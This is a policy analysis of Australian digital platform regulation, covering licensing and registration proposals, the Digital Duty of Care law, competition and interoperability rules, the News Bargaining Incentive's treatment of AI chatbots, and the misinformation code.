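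Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care legislation on 25 November 2026. The law increases penalties to 5% of global revenue and exempts low-risk small businesses (So, 2026, *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation*). Academics quoted in that article said the law would also let people sue platforms for harm, which the original plan did not. The law covers AI chatbot providers as well as social media and gaming services (Telecompaper, *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care legislation for online platforms*). The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee examined provisions including risk assessments, complaint processes, transparency measures and investigative powers (*Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026*, 2026).

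That is much of what Nicholls wanted to put in licence conditions, and Parliament did it without requiring platforms to hold a licence. Licensing would still add a local defendant, proof that it can pay, and the threat of losing the licence. The local defendant may matter more now, because a person suing alone is much less able than a regulator to pursue a company overseas.

Johnson and Ambrose (2026), writing for an American technology think tank in *Comments to Australia's Senate Standing Committees on Environment and Communications*, objected to the duty's broad definitions, the risk to encryption and the prospect of frivolous lawsuits. The first two objections would apply equally to a licence condition with the same wording.

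### Registration as a simpler first step

By June 2026 Nicholls had a fallback. Feedback on the licensing report suggested that people would be more willing to accept a licence if something simpler came first, wrote Nicholls (2026), in *Supplementary Report*. He proposed platform registration, which would have to secure three results:

1. An entity in Australia that can sue or be sued, so that a claimant doesn't have to start with a company overseas.
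2. A link between that entity and the products and services supplied in Australia, so that it can't say another company is responsible.
3. An assurance that the entity can pay for the consequences of legal or regulatory action. Without this, a shell company with an empty bank account would do.

Nicholls described these as the outcomes of a licensing regime. They are narrower than those set out in the February report, with no continuing supervision or conditions on how a platform behaves. But they are close to the licence he described on the podcast, which might cost a dollar, last forever and require only a local entity responsible for everything the company supplies in Australia. In his July evidence to the royal commission, he returned to calling the scheme a licence. A platform would register with the communications regulator, nominate an entity with an Australian address, file a certificate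 of financial sufficiency and designate a principal entity.

Whether a scheme is called licensing or registration matters less than whether the government can attach rules about conduct and withdraw permission when a platform breaks them. Even registration needs some penalty for companies that refuse to register, and a fine is hard to collect from a company with no assets in Australia. If the government blocks unregistered platforms instead, registration works more like a licence.

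### A hypothetical case

Suppose an American company with no Australian office sells subscriptions to a health chatbot. The chatbot tells a diabetic woman in Brisbane that she can stop taking insulin. She ends up in hospital, and lost wages and medical bills cost her A$40,000.

Without either scheme, she may well have a claim under the Australian Consumer Law. But she would have to serve papers in the United States, possibly argue about jurisdiction, and then ask an American court to enforce any judgment, which few people would do for A$40,000.

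Under licensing, the outcome depends largely on whether the company needs a licence. It may be too small, or its chatbot may not count as a platform. If it needs one, the regulator could have required it to assess the risk of bad medical advice before she subscribed, which might have prevented the injury. Afterwards, she could ask for a human to review her complaint, or sue the principal entity. If the company did nothing, the regulator could move towards suspending its licence.

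Under registration, nobody checks a chatbot in advance. Someone who suffers a loss can find the responsible entity on the register and sue it in Australia, and the financial assurance makes it likely that they can collect any damages. They still have to prove that the entity broke the law and caused their loss.

Nicholls has a legal theory that might help her. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury awarded US$6 million against Meta and Google over addictive design. He told BarNet Open Law that Australians could bring similar claims without proving negligence, because consumer law treats software as goods and makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects. He thought such a claim had "a good prospect of success" for an app but not for a website, which is a service. On this theory, her claim would be stronger if she had used the app. He made it sound a little too easy, because she would still need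 evidence that the app was unsafe and that the defect caused her injury.

### Objections to both schemes

Nicholls answers the concern about cost with a one-dollar fee, but risk assessments, reports and proof of financial capacity cost far more, and they would burden a start-up much more than Meta. According to the report, good behaviour is an ordinary business cost, which is a reasonable position for a large platform. Exempting small companies would spare the start-up these costs, but the woman in Brisbane might then have nobody local to sue.

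Some companies might leave Australia rather than comply. Nicholls replies that access to the Australian market is a privilege and that innovative economies already regulate platforms. But a company has more to lose by leaving the EU than by leaving Australia. A major platform probably wouldn't give up its Australian advertising revenue to avoid registering, though a small AI company might leave. Closing YouTube by revoking its registration would hurt so many users and businesses that a government might never do it, and Google knows that. Some users would also get around a block with a virtual private network, which hides their location.

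Trade is a harder objection, and Nicholls's answers to it are his weakest. He said the government had rejected licensing because of the free trade agreement with the United States, and replied that a licence would apply equally to TikTok and to any successful Australian network. He added that the United States had itself breached the agreement on tariffs, and thought the government needed "a little bit of backbone". But the Australian Government raised trade obligations against the local-presence requirement, not against licensing. As Dowling reported, the agreement stops Australia from forcing American companies to hold an Australian address, and applying the same rule to TikTok wouldn't change that. Registration is simpler than licensing, but it keeps the local-presence requirement, which is the part most exposed to a trade complaint. Australia might be able to rely on one of the agreement's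 exceptions, or settle for the contact point, which would help with serving documents but wouldn't guarantee that anyone can pay.

A licence could also give the government power over speech. Since 1992 the High Court has held that the constitution implies a freedom of political communication, so a law that burdens it must be proportionate to a legitimate purpose. Suspending a social network before an election would burden that freedom, whereas requiring a platform to name a defendant hardly would. The royal commission showed how easily the question of whether a platform should operate can mix with objections to its content. Its senior counsel criticised X's conduct and the antisemitic content on it, then questioned whether X ought to have "a social licence to operate in Australia", the Australian Jewish News' *Withering assessment* reported. Nicholls suggested that platforms could limit the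 sharing of "borderline material", some of which would presumably be lawful.

Nicholls was not worried about regulators having too much discretion, because almost all they can do is go to court, and he trusts the federal courts to decide cases on their merits. That is a good answer for fines and lawsuits, but it applies to suspending a platform only if Parliament leaves that decision to a judge.

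### Critical infrastructure and data centres

The licensing report also compares platforms with critical infrastructure, where the law makes accountability a condition of doing business. Yet Nicholls thought the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act had gaps. According to the University of Sydney's catalogue of his work, the Act does not explicitly cover AI services or content delivery networks, and it lists space technology as a sector without defining any critical assets in it.

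The word "explicit" matters for AI because the Act does cover data storage and processing. It may therefore apply to the cloud service that runs an AI model but not to the company that developed the model. A hospital that depends on a model hosted in the United States could lose the service because of a decision by the developer, even if every Australian data centre is working. Press accounts of the proposed AI safety regulator don't mention a duty to keep services running.

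Nicholls also gave evidence to the New South Wales inquiry into data centres on 8 May 2026, alongside Deanna D'Alessandro, a professor at the same university. In written answers to further questions, they referred to legislation, corporate structures and overseas comparisons, and noted that the state was still developing some of its policy. Corporate structure matters for data centres much as it does for platforms, because the building's owner, its operator and the AI company renting the computers may all be different. But a state has power over a building within its borders that it lacks over a model run from overseas.

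## Market power, payment for news and misinformation

A licence would make a platform easier to sue, but it wouldn't give users an alternative to the platform. That lack of choice is a problem for competition law, and AI may make it worse. Andrew Leigh, an economist who was then Australia's assistant minister for competition, gave five reasons in a September 2023 speech. Advanced models need expensive chips, which most start-ups can't afford. Established companies hold private data that their rivals can't get. Network effects, which make a service more valuable as more people use it, favour companies that already have the most users. Skilled staff don't move easily between employers. And some developers release a model openly to attract users, then close it later.

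*Antitrust & AI supply chains* leaves open whether one or two firms will take most of the market or whether AI will bring in new kinds of business, but it argues that it is "far easier to keep markets contestable" than to restore competition afterwards. This is a reason to intervene early, whereas in Nicholls's MySpace example a regulator acts too early against a firm that is about to lose anyway.

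### Misuse of market power

Australian law forbids a company with substantial market power from doing anything that has the purpose or likely effect of substantially lessening competition. The law allows a company to be a monopoly and to charge monopoly prices. A search company can keep 90% of the market because people prefer its product, but it may break the law if it uses that position to shut out a rival chatbot.

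In his 2023 oration, Nicholls thought this was enough, because misuse was "the likely problem" with the big technology firms. He also observed that the ACCC had not used the misuse provisions, which Parliament had rewritten a few years earlier, against Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon or Microsoft. This weakens his argument, because although the firms may have done nothing wrong, such cases may also be too slow and expensive for a regulator to bring. Two months later the government accepted the ACCC's finding that existing competition law was not enough on its own to deal with harms from digital platforms.

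Courts have since shown that the provisions can work against such firms. In 2025 they found that Apple and Google had misused their market power through their app stores, but Epic Games, a wealthy private company, brought those cases. The ACCC took Google to court that August over deals under which Telstra and Optus installed only Google's search engine on the Android phones they sold. Google agreed to a A$55 million penalty, but that case concerned anticompetitive agreements, which a different part of the Act covers.

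Nicholls also noted in 2023 that Google search had looked like a monopoly until Microsoft added GPT-4, an OpenAI model, to its Bing search engine at no extra charge. One source put Bing's share at 6.8% in May and 9.2% in July. He admitted that other sources were less optimistic, and two months of data can't show much. Later evidence gives stronger support to his general idea that AI could challenge Google's position. The Law Council of Australia's *News bargaining incentive* points out that the judge in the American government's case against Google found AI was disrupting search enough to affect the choice of remedies. But Google has also put AI summaries above its own search results, so AI may also help it keep its position.

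The ACCC is worried about that possibility. In a note to the OECD, *Competition and Consumer Policy in Digital Markets* (2026), it warned that a large platform might exclude rivals by bundling its AI product with a search engine, messaging app or operating system that people already use. Mergers are another route. Csorgo and Cass-Gottlieb (2025), the ACCC's chief economist and its chair, described digital platforms as "serial acquirers" and thought competition agencies had generally been too lenient with them.

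### Interoperability

Nicholls's preferred answer to this kind of power comes from telecommunications. Since 1997 the ACCC has been able to "declare" a bottleneck service, one that competitors can't do without, and its owner must then give them access on non-discriminatory terms. One aim is any-to-any connectivity, so that a customer of one phone company can call a customer of any other. Without it, a new phone company's customers would have almost nobody to call, which is the problem a new messaging app faces in competing with WhatsApp.

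The EU's Digital Markets Act applies the same idea to platforms. The Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, divides the Act's duties into horizontal duties, which apply between competing services, and vertical duties, which apply between a platform and the products that run on it.

Under the horizontal duty, broadly, a large messaging service designated by the European Commission must publish the technical terms for connecting to it. If a smaller service asks to connect, the large one has three months to make basic messaging work. Users can then choose to write to each other across the two apps. Under the vertical duty, the owner of a phone's operating system must give other companies' watches, headphones or assistants access to the same functions as its own products.

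In *Ex Ante Interoperability Regulation for Competitive Digital Markets* (2025), Ian Brown, Chris Marsden and Nicholls called interoperability "an effective behavioral remedy" for platform dominance. A behavioural remedy changes what a company does without breaking it up. They traced the idea in Europe and Australia from the 1990s, noted a "curious lack of enforcement in the 2000s", and compared recent laws in the EU, the United Kingdom and Australia.

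The EU writes the same list of duties into law for every gatekeeper. Britain's competition authority writes requirements for each firm it designates, which lets it fit the duty to the problem but takes longer. Australia has only a proposal. The law firm JWS (2025) explained that the government would designate platforms and impose a mandatory code for each type of service. The codes would cover tying, limits on interoperability, and platforms favouring their own products. App stores, mobile operating systems and advertising technology would probably come first. Treasury (2024) gave the example of people who can't switch phone brands without losing data.

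The proposal has moved slowly. It grew out of an ACCC inquiry that began in 2020, to which Nicholls and his UNSW colleague Katharine Kemp made a submission in 2022. The government supported new rules in principle in December 2023 and began consulting on them a year later. The ACCC repeated its support in March 2025, but the government doesn't appear to have introduced a bill since then. The International Center for Law & Economics, an American think tank, opposed the plan, arguing that it copied the EU's mistakes. It also noted that only a handful of countries had passed such laws, which is a fair reply to the claim that Australia is falling behind but doesn't show that the rules would fail.

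Brown, Marsden and Nicholls ended with how regulators could increase competition among emerging platforms, "especially AI", and what part interoperability should play. They name no specific duty for AI companies in the abstract, and it isn't obvious what the best one would be. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, warned in *Mandated interoperability in digital markets* that a duty to interoperate can entrench immature technology when a market is changing quickly. It also saw less need for such a duty where people can easily use several services at once. Both points apply to chatbots. Someone can ask two chatbots the same question, whereas a WhatsApp user can't easily move a family group to another app.

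The case for vertical duties is stronger. If a phone's built-in assistant can read the calendar and send messages but a rival assistant can't, a better model won't help the rival much. *Innovation or Infringement* (2026) suggests that dominant platforms could stay within EU competition law by letting competing AI services connect to them. But *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) warns that a choice of several AI applications may mean little if they all depend on the same cloud company, chips or model. The right to take one's data elsewhere is also of little practical use if no other service can read the format. An interoperability rule written only for chatbots would miss most of these problems.

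### The News Media Bargaining Code

Australia has gone further in making platforms pay for news than in making them interoperate. Nicholls has written about the News Media Bargaining Code since 2020, and in the oration he used it as an example of regulation that protects a whole sector instead of consumers. The Code, which Parliament passed in 2021, has four steps:

1. The Treasurer designates a platform, after considering whether it has much more bargaining power than news businesses and whether it already pays them enough.
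2. A news business registers, by showing that it produces qualifying news, serves an Australian audience and meets professional standards.
3. The business notifies the platform that it wants to bargain. Both sides must negotiate in good faith, with the help of a mediator if necessary.
4. If they can't agree on payment, each side makes a final offer and an arbitration panel normally has to choose one of the two. An extreme offer will probably lose, so both sides have a reason to be moderate.

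The Code worked as a threat, since Google and Meta made deals with publishers even though the Treasurer didn't designate either company. Facebook blocked news in Australia for about a week in February 2021, then restored it after the government amended the bill.

Estimates usually put the deals at A$200–250 million a year. Rod Sims, who chaired the ACCC when it designed the Code, wrote in The Guardian that the deals had produced around A$1 billion in total, which is consistent with A$200 million a year. He called the Code "extremely successful", though he is not a neutral judge of it.

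The News Media Bargaining Code's weakness was that it applied only to platforms that carry news. In March 2024 Meta announced that it would not renew its deals with Australian news publishers. The government could have designated Meta under the code, but Meta could have responded by removing news from Facebook and Instagram, as it had in Canada. Publishers would then have lost their Facebook readers and still received no payment from Meta.

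### The News Bargaining Incentive

Platforms can't avoid the News Bargaining Incentive by removing news, because they owe a charge whether or not they carry it. They can reduce the charge by paying publishers. Parliament passed the incentive on 20 August 2026, and it took effect a week later, according to the ATO's *News bargaining incentive*.

The charge applies to corporate groups that have more than A$250 million a year in Australian digital advertising revenue and run either a social media service with over 5 million monthly Australian users or a search service with over 10 million. *Meta, Google, TikTok, and LinkedIn now face an Australian news law* (Stan, 2026) named those four as the platforms in scope and gave the rate as 2.5%, which was the government's figure earlier in August. *Changes to Australia’s news media bargaining laws* (2026), the law firm JWS's summary of the final legislation,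 gives 2.75%. In Sarah Henderson's *Coalition secures stronger deal for Australian journalism*, the opposition said it had negotiated the increase.

A platform that earns A$1 billion from Australian advertising would owe a charge of A$27.5 million. Each dollar it pays to a large publisher reduces the charge by A$1.50, and each dollar it pays to a small or medium one reduces it by A$2. It could cancel the charge with about A$18.3 million in deals with large publishers, or A$13.75 million with smaller ones. It needs deals with at least eight news groups to qualify, and no single deal can cancel more than a quarter of the charge.

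If a platform pays the charge instead, the government passes the money to news organisations. Julie Eisenberg of the University of Technology Sydney (2026) explained that a tenth goes to the news agency Australian Associated Press and to grants for very small publishers. Registered publishers share the rest according to how many editorial workers they employ, not counting presenters and commentators, with extra weight for smaller, regional and diverse outlets. Eisenberg thought power "hasn't really shifted", because platforms still decide whether to make deals and with whom.

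George Argyrous, Terry Flew, Timothy Koskie, Nicholls and Agata Stepnik made five recommendations in their December 2025 *Submission to the News Bargaining Incentive*. The first was to consider extending the scheme to major generative AI platforms. Two others were that the government decide which platforms are significant by their gross Australian revenue, including goods and services tax, and that it count the revenue of the whole company.

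The April 2026 draft came close to this. It used a corporate group's total Australian revenue, as IPwars' *Australia’s proposed Media bargaining incentive* (2026) set out. The final law counts only digital advertising revenue, without the tax. A company that earns its money from AI chatbot subscriptions could therefore have tens of millions of users and still fall below the threshold. The MLex news service reported that the Local and Independent News Association, which represents small publishers, objected to an advertising test for this reason.

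The submission's fourth recommendation was to consider letting small publishers bargain collectively. Parliament instead helped them mainly through the double credit, the grants and the eight-deal minimum, which the government had raised from four. A publisher with three staff may still struggle to get a meeting with Google, and collective bargaining would have dealt with that more directly.

The five authors got part of what they wanted on the fifth point, stronger reporting. Publishers that take money from the fund must report in detail and maintain their editorial staffing, and they face a penalty of A$43,680 if they don't report. The communications department must also report to Parliament each year. But Eisenberg mentions no similar duty for publishers to explain how they spend money from private deals, which the scheme is meant to encourage.

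### Generative AI and copyright

The law excludes any search service that relies solely or mainly on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. It still covers a search engine that only uses one to summarise results. ChatGPT is therefore excluded, while Google's search engine is covered even when its AI summary answers the same question from the same newspaper article.

James Meese of RMIT University called this a "missed opportunity" in *‘Do it once, do it right’* (2026), published by the Public Interest Journalism Initiative (PIJI). Publishers choose to post on social media, and the posts link back to their websites, but a chatbot can give readers the substance of an article without sending them to the publisher's website. PIJI also cited a University of Canberra finding that nearly one in ten Australians used tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Perplexity for news in 2026.

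Meese also saw a case for waiting so that the changes could be made once and properly. The government plans to present copyright reforms in early 2027 that would deal with AI's effects on both news and other creative work. Rita Matulionyte of Macquarie University considered even that timetable unrealistically fast. She pointed to the EU, which in 2019 let people copy lawfully accessed text for data mining unless the owner objected. Generative AI arrived a few years later and greatly changed the consequences of that rule.

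Trade is another reason for caution. The United States already objects to the scheme, and a Republican-linked group has called for a formal trade investigation, according to Treasury Ministers' *Interview with Patricia Karvelas, Afternoon Briefing, ABC* (2026). Including OpenAI would extend the scheme to another American company.

The argument for waiting is fairly good for AI training, where nobody has a settled answer. It is less convincing for chatbots that answer questions about today's news, because they already compete with publishers and a scheme for making platforms pay already exists. Some AI companies do pay publishers. Nine Entertainment signed a deal with Microsoft in July 2026, and News Corp and the Guardian have deals with OpenAI, but few small publishers have anything similar. Parliament couldn't have fixed the problem just by deleting the exclusion, because a chatbot charge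 would still have needed a different revenue test.

Copyright reform could introduce compulsory licensing, under which AI companies would pay a fee and copyright owners couldn't refuse to license their work. Another option is extended collective licensing, which would let a collecting society negotiate for everyone in a field, including non-members, unless they opted out. Matulionyte also raised the possibility of a cultural fund outside copyright law. The government has ruled out an exemption that would let AI companies mine text and data without permission, a position Albanese repeated in July 2026.

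Nicholls appears to have made no public statement on copyright and AI training. Kimberlee Weatherall and Terry Flew wrote the Sydney centre's submission on the subject to a British consultation in February 2025. They supported transparency duties for AI developers and wanted the British government to consider collective licensing, but their views can't be attributed to Nicholls. The Incentive submission's recommendation on generative AI doesn't depend on copyright, since a company could owe the charge without infringing it.

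### The misinformation code

Paying for journalism may increase the supply of reliable news, but it doesn't directly address false claims. Australia deals with those mainly through a voluntary code that the technology industry launched in 2021. In November 2024, the government abandoned a bill that would have let the communications regulator enforce binding rules.

When the industry reviewed its code in 2025, Francesco Bailo, Terry Flew, Nicholls and Daniel Gozman argued that it confused two kinds of harm. According to the abstract in the University of Sydney's catalogue, one is harm to individuals who see dangerous content, and the other is collective harm, when the quality of information declines across the system. For example, a post claiming that bleach cures an infection could injure someone who believes it. Many misleading posts about an election may leave voters unable to tell what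 is true, even if they injure no particular person.

The four authors wanted individual and collective harm handled differently. Platforms would be accountable for preventing individual harm by moderating content. For collective harm, they would contribute to a shared monitoring system that would measure the problem using personas. This avoids asking a platform to delete every dubious post because of the posts' combined effect.

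A persona in this kind of research is usually an invented user with a particular age, location and set of interests. Researchers might create a retired farmer in rural Victoria and a student in Melbourne, then record what a platform recommends to each. If false claims rose from 2% to 8% of the farmer's feed over a year, the system could detect a decline in accuracy that no complaint about a single post would reveal, without anyone reading a real person's feed. The authors said their system would protect "epistemic rights", which are broadly the rights to seek information and form one's own beliefs.

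The method can measure what people are likely to see but not what they believe, and a platform that recognises the test accounts could show them less misinformation than it shows other users. Someone also has to decide which claims are false. That is less dangerous when the result is a statistic than when it is a removal order, but critics of the 2024 bill would probably still object to a government body deciding.

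It also depends on the cooperation of platforms, which can leave a voluntary code. In 2023 Nicholls had little patience even for co-regulation, which is stricter than a voluntary code, but in this joint submission he and his colleagues proposed redesigning the industry's code.
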